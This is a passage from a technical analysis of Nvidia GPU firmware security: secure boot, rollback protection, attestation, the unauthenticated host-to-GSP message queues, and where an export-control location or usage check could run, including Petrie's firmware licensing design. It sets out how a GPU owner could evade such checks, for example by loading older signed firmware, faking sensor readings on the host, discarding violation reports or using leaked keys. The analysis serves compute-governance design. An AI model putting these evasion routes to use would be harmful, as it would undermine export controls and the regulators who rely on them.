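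The GPU must calculate *m* itself. The message to the FSP includes a hash, but if the FSP used that hash without recalculating it, the owner could send genuine firmware's hash and signature with an altered file. To prevent a swap between the check and the launch, SEC2 copies Booter before checking it, according to the kernel documentation. Gu and colleagues describe the same order for GSP-FMC and GSP-RM.

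Copying the firmware first helps only if the host can't alter the GPU's copy afterwards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, but doesn't explain how.

Something inside the GPU must also determine whether the public key in the message is acceptable. If the FSP accepted any key the host sent, the owner could generate a new pair of RSA keys, sign altered firmware with the secret key, send the matching public key, and pass the signature check. A common solution is to store a hash of each approved key in read-only memory or fuses, and compare the hash of the arriving key with the stored ones. Storing hashes saves space, because a SHA-384 hash takes up 48 bytes while the modulus of an RSA-3K key takes up 384.

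The kernel documentation states only that the FSP checks the signature against the supplied key and hash. It doesn't identify the trust anchor, the fixed reference that ties the key to Nvidia. One almost certainly exists, because secure boot would stop nobody without it and Nvidia states that only firmware it has signed will run. It is still worth a reviewer's time to confirm where the approved keys are stored and whether Nvidia can revoke one.

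The host can still damage or withhold the files, in which case the GPU doesn't start properly. The host also supplies inputs that neither account describes as signed, including the memory sizes and the start-up parameters. GSP-FMC and GSP-RM have to handle these inputs safely even if the owner has chosen malicious values.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature usually means that Nvidia released exactly this code. Nertney and Mandakolathur conclude that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", a claim about where the code came from and whether anyone has changed it.

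Code signed by Nvidia may still be old. Nvidia has signed GSP firmware for every driver release since 2021, and if it added a location check tomorrow, the earlier releases would lack it. The code may also have bugs that nobody had found when Nvidia signed it. And the check may be incomplete. For example, the signature would be just as valid on a version of GSP-RM that verified location only at start-up as on one that verified it every hour.

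Signatures on code also don't cover the settings the code reads. The FSP lets software read and change certain device settings without a firmware update, through what Nvidia calls Product Reconfiguration Control. The kernel documentation's examples are error correction in memory, confidential computing mode, the sharing of a GPU among virtual machines, and the links between GPUs. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at later starts. If Nvidia made a usage or location check depend on such a setting, it would also have to prevent the owner from changing the setting.

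### Whether the GPU rejects old firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual method of rollback protection as a ratchet, in which the stored minimum version can rise but never fall. Any signed release at or above that minimum will run, so Nvidia would have to raise the minimum each time it fixed a serious flaw.

There is public evidence of such protection for the H100, but it concerns different firmware. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the GPU. According to the brief, the CEC chip provides rollback protection and key revocation, and authenticates "the contents of the GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU may boot. That ROM is on the board and keeps its contents when the power is off. GSP-FMC and GSP-RM come with each driver, and the host supplies them again at every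 start, so the brief does not show that the GPU would reject old versions of them. Petrie infers from the brief that the H100 has the main security features needed for a licensing scheme in firmware. The inference is sound for a check in the board's firmware, but not necessarily for one in GSP-RM.

Boards without the CEC have some protection too. In an undated notice about a shortage of an earlier CEC chip, Nvidia told customers that it would sell some products both with and without the chip. The versions without it would keep secure boot and firmware rollback protection, because the GPU has its own root of trust, but they would lose firmware attestation. A buyer who needs to verify the firmware remotely would have to check those products' part numbers as well as their model names.

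For Hopper GPUs on HGX boards, the kind that data center servers use, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that systems using confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the VBIOS configuration that affects every Hopper version up to and including 1.7.1. Neither source connects the cutoff to the flaw, and "not supported" may not mean "impossible". Still, the matching version numbers are what one would expect if Nvidia had blocked downgrades to keep owners from going back to the flawed firmware.

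The compatibility matrix's notes and the two accounts of the Hopper boot sequence give no comparable figure for GSP-FMC or GSP-RM. Neither account includes a step that compares a version with a stored minimum. Such a step could still exist, because the FSP could check a version number in GSP-FMC's signed file without involving the host.

The kernel documentation hints at version checking on Ampere, though again in the board's firmware. The FWSEC file can hold several signatures and has a field for signature versions. This layout could let one file work on chips with different stored minimum versions, but the documentation doesn't explain the field.

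Nvidia maintains several driver branches at once, which makes a strict minimum version for GSP-RM awkward. In May 2026 it fixed a set of flaws in three Linux branches, with versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Each driver needs the GSP firmware from its own release, so a GPU that rejected any firmware older than the newest it had run could not go back from the 595 branch to the 535 branch, even though Nvidia was maintaining both. If Nvidia enforces a minimum for GSP-RM, it more likely uses a separate security number, which fixed releases in different branches could share.

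Until Nvidia documents a minimum version, a cautious evaluator should assume that the owner can load any GSP-RM release Nvidia has signed for that GPU.

### Asking the GPU which firmware it loaded

Attestation lets a remote party detect old firmware even if the GPU accepts it. Gu and colleagues describe the process for an H100 in confidential computing mode. Nvidia issues a certificate for the unique secret key in each chip. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from this secret and hashes of the firmware it has loaded, and it uses the second key to sign the attestation report. The report identifies the driver and VBIOS versions and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU back to Nvidia, using its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate so that a malicious driver cannot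 substitute another. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then checks the signature on the report, downloads the expected hashes for the stated versions from Nvidia, and compares them with those in the report to confirm that the GPU is in the expected state.

In Gu and colleagues' setting, the verifier runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine, on the same computer as the GPU. The GPU's owner could change a verifier on that computer to approve anything, so an outside authority should receive the signed report and check it on its own computer.

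In a company talk, Nvidia said the FSP produces the report, but in its patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

If the owner exploited a flaw in GSP-RM after start-up to change its behavior, the recorded hashes would stay the same. The expected hashes come from Nvidia, so a match shows that the firmware is an official release, which may or may not do what a regulator wants.

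A verifier can set its own minimum firmware version by rejecting any report that lists an outdated release. But the GPU would keep working with that release, so the rejection needs some consequence, such as an inspection. The owner could also run current firmware when a report was due and an older release the rest of the time. Petrie proposes adding the ratchet's value to the report if it isn't already there. The verifier would then learn which firmware the GPU can still load as well as which it has loaded. This would help with GSP-RM only if the ratchet covered GSP-RM.

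### Flaws in signed firmware

Nvidia's security bulletins show that its GPU firmware has flaws, but they rarely make clear whether the GSP is involved. The clearest recent example is the bulletin of 30 September 2026. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 98 flaws in the display driver, 63 of them of high severity, in components including the Windows and Linux kernel drivers and firmware. The flaws include reading and writing outside the intended memory, using memory after it has been released, and faulty access controls. Some could let an attacker run code. The report doesn't give the number of flaws in firmware or identify the processors affected.

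Nvidia fixed the September flaws in new driver versions. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists 615.71.09 among those for Linux. That driver's branch is too new to support Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, which have no GSP, so the update must also cover newer GPUs, although the article presents it as one for those three generations. GSP-RM comes with the driver, so a fix for it would reach owners the same way, and an owner who wanted to keep the flaw could choose not to install the update.

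The May 2026 bulletin has less bearing on the GSP. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) describes its 15 flaws individually and doesn't place any of them in GSP firmware. With most of them, an attacker needs an ordinary user account on the machine and could then crash the system or gain powers that the account should not have. An owner with administrator rights already has such powers on the host. The number of flaws in a bulletin is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a location rule. That risk depends on whether any of the flaws would let the host change what the GPU's own firmware does.

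The VBIOS flaw from September 2025 comes closer to that kind. It could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access, which engineers use to look inside a running chip. But Nvidia lists only denial of service as a possible result, and RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 4.2 out of 10. The flaw also affected Blackwell systems with firmware up to version 1.2.0. In November 2025 Nvidia disclosed flaws in DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. GCVE (2025) places one of them in a component called SROOT firmware, whose name suggests a role in secure start-up. DGX Spark is a different product from the data center GPUs, so its flaws are evidence about Nvidia's firmware in general and not about GSP-RM.

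These bulletins do not show that anyone has found an exploitable flaw in GSP-RM, but they also give little reason to think that such a large body of closed code has none.

Nvidia has tried to make such flaws rarer and harder to exploit. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025) summarizes a talk that two Nvidia engineers gave at the Black Hat security conference about the company's RISC-V processors. They described hardware that detects some kinds of memory error and some attempts to divert a program from its intended path. They also described a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs on the same processor apart. Nvidia has formally verified this kernel, meaning that it has proved mathematically that the code has certain properties. If Nvidia put a check in its own compartment, the kernel could keep a flaw elsewhere in the firmware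 from affecting it, but would not correct a mistake in the check itself.

### Leaked keys and physical attacks

An owner could also get past secure boot without finding a flaw in the code. Petrie notes that someone could steal Nvidia's secret signing key, or persuade an employee to put a backdoor into an official release. With the key, an owner could make altered firmware pass as genuine on every GPU that accepts the key. Attestation should expose this firmware, since its hash would not match any release that Nvidia lists, but it would not expose a backdoor in an official release, whose hash Nvidia would list as correct. The H100 brief mentions key revocation for the board's firmware, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe a way to revoke the key for GSP-FMC.

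Physical attacks target the chip or its wiring. One kind briefly disturbs a processor's power or clock to cause an error, ideally while the processor is checking a signature. The engineers at Black Hat described hardware protections against such glitches. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should withstand basic physical attacks, such as placing a device on the PCIe connection to read the traffic, but they exclude sophisticated ones.

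That exclusion is easier to accept when protecting a cloud customer, whose data is on the GPU for a limited time, than when enforcing a location rule. A smuggler may keep the GPUs for years and can accept ruining a few while learning how to attack them. Petrie counters that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, whereas an owner could apply a leaked key or a software flaw to all of them at little extra cost.

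## Tracing what passes between the host driver and the GPU's firmware

Even genuine GSP-RM firmware receives its requests from the host and returns its results to the host. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the host can read or change in transit, and whether GSP-RM accepts requests only from Nvidia's own driver. The public evidence is better on this than on secure boot, because the code at the host's end of the channel is open source.

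### Two queues in the host's memory

The host driver and GSP-RM exchange messages through a block of host memory that the GPU can also access. In Nvidia's published source for this part of the driver, the host allocates the block and divides it into a command queue, which carries requests to the GSP, and a status queue, which carries back results and notices of events such as memory faults. Each queue is 256 kilobytes by default. A table at the start of the block lists the physical address of each of its pages so that the GSP can find them.

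Each queue is a ring. In the Linux kernel's source code for Nova, the driver project that includes nova-core, a queue has one page of headers and 63 pages for messages. The sender writes a message at the write pointer and then moves the pointer past it. The receiver reads from the read pointer and then moves it forward. After the last message page, each pointer returns to the first. The queue is empty when the two pointers are equal.

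By design, only the GSP writes to the status queue, and the driver reads it. The GPU cannot enforce this convention because the queue is in host memory. Outside confidential computing mode, an owner's software can overwrite a reply after the GSP has written it.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a message has a queue header, an RPC header and a payload. The queue header includes the message's sequence number, its length in pages and a checksum. The RPC header identifies the function the host requests, and the payload holds the parameters. A message can be up to 16 pages long. The driver splits a longer one into several and gives the later pieces a function number that marks them as continuations.

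To calculate the checksum, the driver treats the message as a series of 8-byte words and combines them with exclusive or (⊕), an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

*X* = *w*₁ ⊕ *w*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *w*ₙ

It then combines the upper and lower halves of *X* in the same way and stores the resulting 32-bit number in the header. When the receiver repeats the calculation over the whole message, including the stored checksum, the result should be zero. This catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because the formula uses no secret key and anyone can calculate a new checksum for an altered message. In Nvidia's published code, the host driver appears to check zero bytes of each reply outside confidential computing mode, so the test would always pass.

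### The life of one request

A control call goes through these steps if GSP-RM has to do the work:

1. The program calls a user-space library, which passes the request to the kernel through a device file such as /dev/nvidiactl. Most control requests take this route, according to a design document for gVisor, software that isolates programs from the computer they run on.
2. The host RM checks the caller and copies the parameters from the program's memory into its own.
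3. It builds a message from the function number and the parameters, and adds a sequence number and a checksum.
4. It waits for space in the command queue, for up to a second per page, and copies the message in.
5. It moves the write pointer forward and writes to a register on the GPU to alert the GSP.
6. GSP-RM reads the message, does the work and writes the result to the status queue.
7. The host RM finds the result, tests the checksum and sequence number, and moves the read pointer forward.
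8. It copies the result into the program's memory, and the library returns it to the program.

Only step 6 takes place on the GPU. In Nvidia's code, requests that the host RM can answer from its cache skip steps 3 to 7.

The tests in step 7 are meant to catch faults. If a reply has the wrong sequence number, the host driver logs possible memory corruption and tries again, skipping old messages if necessary. A modified driver could leave out the tests or accept any reply.

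A driver can also ignore the reply. According to the kernel documentation, Nouveau can wait for the whole reply, wait for it and discard it, or carry on as soon as it has sent the command. If a check in GSP-RM reported a violation and relied on the host to act, the owner's driver could therefore discard the report. GSP-RM would have to act on the violation itself, for example by lowering the clocks.

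The firmware also sends some requests to the host. Fernandes, in *[PATCH v4 00/13] nova-core*, a set of changes to Nova from November 2025, added a component that interprets instructions from the firmware during the last stages of starting the GSP. So GSP-RM depends on the host for part of its start-up as well as for its inputs.

### Following a temperature reading

Temperature is a harmless example of a value that passes from the GPU to a program on the host. On older GPUs, Nouveau read the sensor itself. With GSP firmware, the GSP controls the sensors, so Nouveau had no temperature to report. In July 2026, Ahmed, in *[PATCH 0/6] drm/nouveau*, proposed a way to restore the readings.

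The proposal uses a shared memory buffer called RM User Shared Data, which the firmware fills with temperatures, power draw, clock speeds and other readings. Nouveau needs two control calls to use it. One registers the buffer with GSP-RM, and the other specifies which groups of readings to update and how often. After that, the readings arrive without a separate message for each one. Updating uses power, so the GSP stops refreshing a group about ten seconds after the last read. The method requires firmware from the R570 branch or later.

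| Step | Where it happens | Can host software change the value? |
|---|---|---|
| The GSP reads the sensor | GPU | Not by this route |
| The GSP writes the value to the shared buffer | GPU, writing to memory it shares with the host | Yes, once the value is in the buffer |
| Nouveau reads the buffer and converts the value | Host kernel | Yes |
| The kernel makes the value available as a file | Host kernel | Yes |
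| A monitoring program reads the file and displays or sends the value | Host user space | Yes |

Ahmed doesn't describe any signature on the readings. A program that reads 40 °C from the file can't tell whether the GSP measured that temperature or someone on the host made it up.

With Nvidia's own driver, the reading passes through the host RM and the user-space management library and may then reach nvidia-smi. According to Nvidia's manual, that tool prints its results as text or saves them as CSV or XML files, which anyone can edit. The same shared buffer also carries power and utilization figures, which an inspector might want as evidence of how someone had used a GPU. An inspector who collected them this way would depend on the owner's software for every figure.

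The path could become shorter, though Nvidia has not committed to this. Replying to the proposal, Nvidia engineer Tijanic (2026), in *Re: [PATCH 0/6] drm/nouveau* wrote that the original idea was to let programs read the buffer directly once its format was stable. But Tijanic was reluctant to allow this even then, because programs could easily misread the data, and suggested revisiting the question later. With direct access, programs would not need to go through the kernel for each read, but the owner would still control the kernel that sets up the buffer and the program that reads it.

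### Which drivers GSP-RM obeys

Nouveau gained support for GSP-RM in Linux 6.7, as Corbet reported in *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (2023), which covers a talk by Dave Airlie, the maintainer of Linux's graphics subsystem. At first, Nouveau supported only one version of the firmware and used it by default only on Ada GPUs, though users could enable it on Turing and Ampere. Even this early support let Nouveau change a GPU's clocks and run it at full speed, as Nvidia's proprietary driver does.

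Nova relies on the GSP even more. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, its developers intend it to replace Nouveau on every GPU that has a GSP. The kernel documentation also explains that Nova starts Nvidia's signed firmware through the FSP on Hopper and Blackwell. Nova is less independent of Nvidia than Nouveau is, because Nvidia engineers write some of it. One of them, Popple (2025), in *[PATCH v4 06/13] gpu*, contributed code for the two queues. Courtney (2026), in *[PATCH 7/9] gpu* then added a general function for sending control calls, so supporting another call takes only some definitions and a short helper function.

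In Linux 6.19, each command that Nova sends to GSP-RM consists of headers, parameters and a checksum. The driver doesn't log in, present a certificate or sign the command. A secret password in the driver would add little protection anyway. Anyone could read it in Nova's public source, and even in a closed driver it would be on a computer that the owner controls.

The GPU authenticates GSP-RM before running it, but GSP-RM does not authenticate the host driver that sends it commands. Anyone designing a check in GSP-RM therefore has to assume that the GPU's owner may control every request it receives, including the parameters and the order in which requests arrive.

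Because GSP-RM's source is closed, this conclusion rests on how the drivers behave. Neither driver uses every command, so GSP-RM could have stricter requirements for some of them, such as a license signed by an outside authority. The owner's driver would deliver the license in the payload but could not forge it, much as it now delivers signed firmware.

Developers outside Nvidia have also written drivers for systems other than Linux. Notebookcheck reported in 2026 that Tiny Corp had released an open-source driver that runs Blackwell GPUs, including the RTX 5090, on Macs. Its performance was still limited, but it is further evidence that even recent Nvidia GPUs work with a driver that Nvidia did not write.

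### An interface that keeps changing

Writing such a driver is still a lot of work. In his 2023 talk, Airlie complained that the firmware has no stable application binary interface (ABI), meaning a fixed layout for the data that two separately built programs exchange. Nvidia supplies files that define the data structures, but the structures change between releases, and many of the calls are undocumented. Airlie suggested generating the definitions automatically and thought that rewriting the driver in the programming language Rust would make this easier. Nova's developers are writing it in Rust.

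Ahmed assumed that the shared buffer for sensor readings was stable and would only gain fields. Tijanic replied, "Don't assume this." Nvidia is reworking the buffer's layout so that later additions won't break existing drivers, but the new layout will be incompatible with the R570 version.

A description of the channel therefore holds only for the firmware version it came from. This is a reason not to build a check around an undocumented call unless Nvidia commits to maintaining that call.

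An unstable interface hinders an owner who wants to evade a check much less than it hinders a Linux developer. The developer has to keep up with new firmware because users buy new GPUs and expect new features. The owner needs a driver that works with just one signed firmware version, and can keep using that version for as long as the GPU accepts it.

### Encrypted messages and readable headers

The description so far applies to a GPU in its normal mode. Confidential computing mode encrypts the channel, and Gu and colleagues tested how well it does so. Their server had eight H100 GPUs and two AMD processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the rest of the host. They assigned one H100 to a protected virtual machine, then intercepted and logged the calls from the driver inside it to GSP-RM and the responses. To decode the log, they extracted the encodings of 1,588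 command types from Nvidia's software development kit. They then examined the same queues from outside the virtual machine by copying the physical memory that held them, which the server's operator could also do.

The commands and results were unreadable from outside the virtual machine. The driver encrypts each command in the virtual machine's private memory before copying it to the queue, and GSP-RM checks and decrypts it before acting on it. Replies go through the same process with a different key. But the table of addresses, the read and write pointers and the message headers were in plain text. An operator could watch calls and replies pass through the queue, and for longer messages could often infer the type of call from the number of pages.

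An operator could also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this could reorder, repeat or omit calls, and they recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well. They present this as a possible weakness and do not describe carrying out such an attack.

Nvidia's source code gives some reason to doubt that an operator could repeat an old command. When the driver encrypts a command, it binds the sequence number to the encrypted contents, so a message with an altered number should fail the check on decryption. If GSP-RM also rejects sequence numbers it has already seen, as the host driver does, it would not run an old command twice. Encryption can't prevent an operator from blocking a message, however.

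In this mode the host also loses direct access to the protected region that makes up most of the GPU's memory. To read or write there, the driver sends GSP-RM an RPC, and the encrypted data crosses through an unprotected buffer. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the RPC accounted for most of the delay. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an operator who timed them could tell large transfers from small ones. This is a modest leak for a cloud customer, but it reveals nothing new to an owner who runs the virtual machine and already knows how much data it is moving.

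### Direct access to registers

Besides using the queues, the host can address the GPU's control registers directly through a 16-megabyte window called BAR0. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window 4 bytes at a time, once in normal mode and once in confidential computing mode, with about 4.2 million reads in each.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential computing mode |
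|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to a firewall in the GPU that hides most registers from the host, which Nvidia calls the BAR0 Decoupler.

The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which of them an owner could change from the host. A zero may mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. Gu and colleagues also don't know what most of the 1,042 remaining fields are for, and they call on Nvidia to explain why the host needs them.

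Gu and colleagues probably overstate the host's access in normal mode when they write that its administrators can freely read and change the GPU's registers and memory. Four out of five reads returned an error, and Ampere GPUs are known to keep some memory closed to the host even in this mode. Still, an owner in normal mode can examine a great many registers without sending GSP-RM a message.

### Whether the encryption restrains the owner

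Confidential computing protects a tenant's virtual machine from the operator of the computer, but a smuggler who uses the GPUs for their own work is both the tenant and the operator.

The encryption keys are inside that virtual machine. When the GPU starts in this mode, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive every other key from it. On an H100, this produces 44 keys: 6 for the GSP, 6 for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU's memory. Nvidia's source code shows that the driver encrypts each command and decrypts each reply. The driver also gives some of the keys to the CUDA libraries.

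An owner who runs the virtual machine controls the driver and therefore holds the encryption keys. Commands from an altered driver arrive correctly encrypted, so GSP-RM cannot distinguish them from commands sent by Nvidia's driver. The owner can also change a reply after the driver has decrypted it. In their experiment, Gu and colleagues could match calls to command types despite the encryption because they controlled the software inside the virtual machine.

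SEC2's checks on commands have the same limitation. In confidential computing mode, SEC2 verifies signatures on certain commands before it runs them, but the driver signs them with a key it shares with the GPU. A valid signature therefore shows only that the command came from the virtual machine, not that it complies with a rule.

Linux 6.19 added initial support in February 2026 for encrypting the PCIe link itself. This could hide more of the traffic from an operator, but the protected connection would still end in the owner's virtual machine.

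In a rental, the effect depends on who is breaking the rule. If the operator has moved the GPUs somewhere illegal, an honest tenant could request a signed attestation report from a GPU, which the operator could block but not alter. If the tenant is breaking a usage rule, the encryption makes enforcement harder because it hides the tenant's commands from the operator.

The register firewall may be more useful against an owner than the encryption. If it restricts the driver inside the virtual machine as well as the rest of the host, the driver has to request changes from GSP-RM that it could otherwise make directly, and GSP-RM could reject them. But the owner can turn the mode off at the next reset, so a rule that relied on the firewall would need signed evidence that the mode was on.

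The encryption would restrain the owner only if someone else decided which software receives the keys. AMD and Intel processors can produce signed evidence of what is running in a protected virtual machine. Nvidia could design a GPU that required this evidence and worked only with drivers on an approved list. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, software in the virtual machine instead checks the GPU, and the user then decides whether to use it.

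Reversing the process would also make the rule depend on how well the host's CPU can protect a virtual machine from someone with physical possession of the host. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies since 2022 that found security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of this protection.

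## Deciding where a usage or location check should run

A usage or location check could run in a separate program on the host, the user-space driver, the host RM, GSP-RM, or the GPU's own security hardware. The choice determines how hard it is for the owner to change the check's code. False inputs can mislead the check wherever it runs, even if its code is intact.

### Five places for a check

The table gives the security hardware two rows because Nvidia can update the FSP's firmware but not a finished circuit.

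| Place | Who can change the code | What changing it takes | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate host program | The owner | Editing, replacing or uninstalling the program | A new version of the program |
| User-space driver | The owner | Patching a closed library, or sending work to the GPU without it | A driver release |
| Host RM | The owner | Editing the published source and rebuilding the module | A driver release |
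| GSP-RM | Nvidia | Nvidia's signing key, or a flaw in secure boot or the firmware | A driver release, if the owner installs it |
| FSP firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia's signing key, a flaw, or a physical attack | New firmware for the board |
| Fixed circuits | Nobody, after manufacture | Physically altering the chip | New chips only |

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, belongs in the first row, because it uses what NVIDIA calls a "host-based agent".

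Moving a check onto the GPU helps only if something authenticates the GPU's firmware. Nothing authenticates it on the Mali GPUs that the MOLE attack targets, so an owner could replace a check in the firmware about as easily as one in a kernel module. *FAARM* proposes a defense that uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm system's main processor. Before the firmware runs, the monitor would verify the maker's signature, compare the version number with a stored counter, load the firmware, and lock the memory that holds it.

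*FAARM* tests this defense only in a software simulation. The simulated monitor blocked all the altered and outdated firmware in 50 attempts at each attack, and the whole procedure took about 1.6 milliseconds. It is not yet known whether the memory lock would hold on a real chip. *FAARM* also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the GPU, but the GPU's owner does.

Another problem is that the published version rule accepts only a version number higher than the last one accepted. Taken literally, this means a GPU that reloads its firmware at each start would reject the same release after a restart. A version minimum for GSP-RM would have to accept the current release every time.

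The code that is hardest for the owner to change tends to have the least information about what the GPU is doing. CUDA receives each request before translating it into hardware commands, so a check in the user-space driver could count calculations, record which program requested them, and refuse any of them. The host RM handles less detail, but it has records of which programs have opened the GPU and how much memory each holds, and it could refuse to set up a queue for a particular program. A separate program usually has to get its information from the driver and can do little on its own except report it.

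GSP-RM receives the host RM's requests but not the work that programs submit, so it could more easily slow down the whole GPU than block one forbidden calculation. The FSP's known work happens at start-up, when it could prevent a GPU without permission from starting. Public descriptions of the FSP don't indicate that it monitors what the GPU computes afterwards. A fixed circuit can observe only the signals its designers connected to it, but it can block those signals directly.

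Firmware is better suited to enforcing simple rules than complicated ones. It needs a clock and a signature to enforce a rule that a GPU may run until Friday, but to enforce a ban on training large AI models it must recognize training, and the best information for that is in software that the owner controls.

Mistakes harm honest users more when the check runs closer to the hardware. If a faulty host program stops sending reports, the GPU keeps working while someone reinstalls the program. A faulty check in CUDA or the host RM could make programs fail or crash the computer, but the owner could go back to the previous driver. As far as public documents show, going back also works for a faulty GSP-RM today. Rollback protection would prevent that, because it would block older versions whether the owner wanted to escape a bad update or the check itself. A fault in the FSP's firmware could stop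 the GPU from starting at all, and a fault in a circuit would last as long as the chip.

A location law might not require any of these. As drafted, the Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip as ways to track location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only the chip signals need code on or near the GPU.

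### Petrie's design for licenses in firmware

In 2024 Petrie published a design for a usage check that could be added to existing AI chips through a firmware update. It is a minimal form of offline licensing, which two groups of researchers had described in broader terms that January. A chip works only while it has a current license from a regulator. The license is a small file, so an owner can request it by email or through a website and carry it to a chip that has no internet connection.

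Each license contains:

- the number of clock cycles for which the chip may run
- the ID of the chip
- an ID for the license itself, so that the chip can recognize a license it has already used
- the regulator's signature on all of this

The check then works in a loop:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. It accepts the license if the chip ID matches, the license ID is higher than any it has used, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature protects it.
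3. If the chip finds no acceptable license, it reports an error, asks for one, and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license ID and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with the chip's clock. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write rules about. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. The check only switches the chip on or off, so it doesn't need to identify what work the chip is doing.

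Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, a realistic speed for a data center GPU, it would last about a week:

10¹⁵ cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

To stop an owner from using a license twice, the chip must record its ID somewhere the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests spare fuses, which are bits that a chip can set once and never reset, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them left. If each license uses up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years:

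100 × 6.8 days ≈ 681 days ≈ 1.9 years

Longer licenses would use up the fuses more slowly. To make 100 fuses last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A stolen GPU could then keep working for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing licenses, and longer if the thief had also taken unused licenses.

The calculation also assumes that the GPU never restarts. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its license when the power goes off. A GPU that was shut down every night would use up a license a day, and 100 fuses would last 100 days. An unreliable power supply would use up an honest owner's licenses in the same way.

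Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without suitable memory. At each start, the chip would create a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign a reply valid only for that request. This needs no fuses, because an old reply does not match a new request. Each restart would have to wait for the regulator's reply, though a computer could reply immediately for owners with standing approval.

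Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection and, unless the chip requests a new license at each start, memory that the owner can't easily modify. Petrie gives medium importance to attestation of the minimum version and of license use, to redundant meters, and to seals or sensors that reveal physical tampering.

### Whether the design fits GSP-RM

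Petrie's design is for AI chips in general and doesn't specify which of a GPU's processors would run the check. GSP-RM is an obvious place for the check because it manages the GPU and Nvidia already signs it. The table applies Petrie's list of attacks to a check placed there.

| Attack | Petrie's defense | If the check were in GSP-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Loading altered or older firmware | Secure boot and a minimum version | Secure boot should stop altered firmware, but Nvidia has not documented a minimum version |
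| Using a license twice | Record used licenses in fuses, or require a fresh request | It is unclear whether GSP-RM can set fuses, so fresh requests are the safer choice |
| Using one license on many chips | A chip ID that is hard to change | The H100 already has a unique identity key |
| Tampering with the meter | Compare several meters and cancel the allowance if they disagree | Plausible, since the GSP manages the clocks |
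| Avoiding the usage check | Tie the check to operations that happen often and are hard to disable | Difficult, since submitting work bypasses GSP-RM |
| Disabling the halt | Depends on how the chip halts | GSP-RM would have to stop queues that already exist, or cut the clocks |
| Stealing the regulator's key | Require signatures from several regulators | The same defense would work |
| Stockpiling licenses | Require signed proof of use before issuing more | The attestation report would have to include license use |

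The most serious problem is that GSP-RM isn't present when the GPU starts, so the host has to supply it each time. Petrie's loop begins whenever the chip starts, as it would if the check were in firmware stored on the board. With GSP-RM, the owner could supply a release from before licensing existed, so the rule would depend on a minimum version requirement that may not exist. From Turing to Hopper, the owner could also run the GPU without GSP-RM.

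Nvidia could close both gaps by making the GPU unusable by default. On Hopper and later GPUs, the FSP starts before any driver loads, and it verifies the program that loads GSP-RM. If the FSP rejected versions without the license check, and if the GPU's arithmetic units stayed off until GSP-RM switched them on, an owner could no longer avoid the check by choosing what the host supplies. Rejecting those versions might need only new FSP firmware. Keeping the arithmetic units off depends on circuits whose design Nvidia has not published, so it may be impossible on GPUs already sold.

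Alternatively, Nvidia could put the license check in the board's firmware and use GSP-RM only to deliver licenses and measure usage. The code that does the check would then be smaller and present at each start. But if an owner could replace the metering code with an older version, the board's firmware would need a way to detect that usage wasn't being counted.

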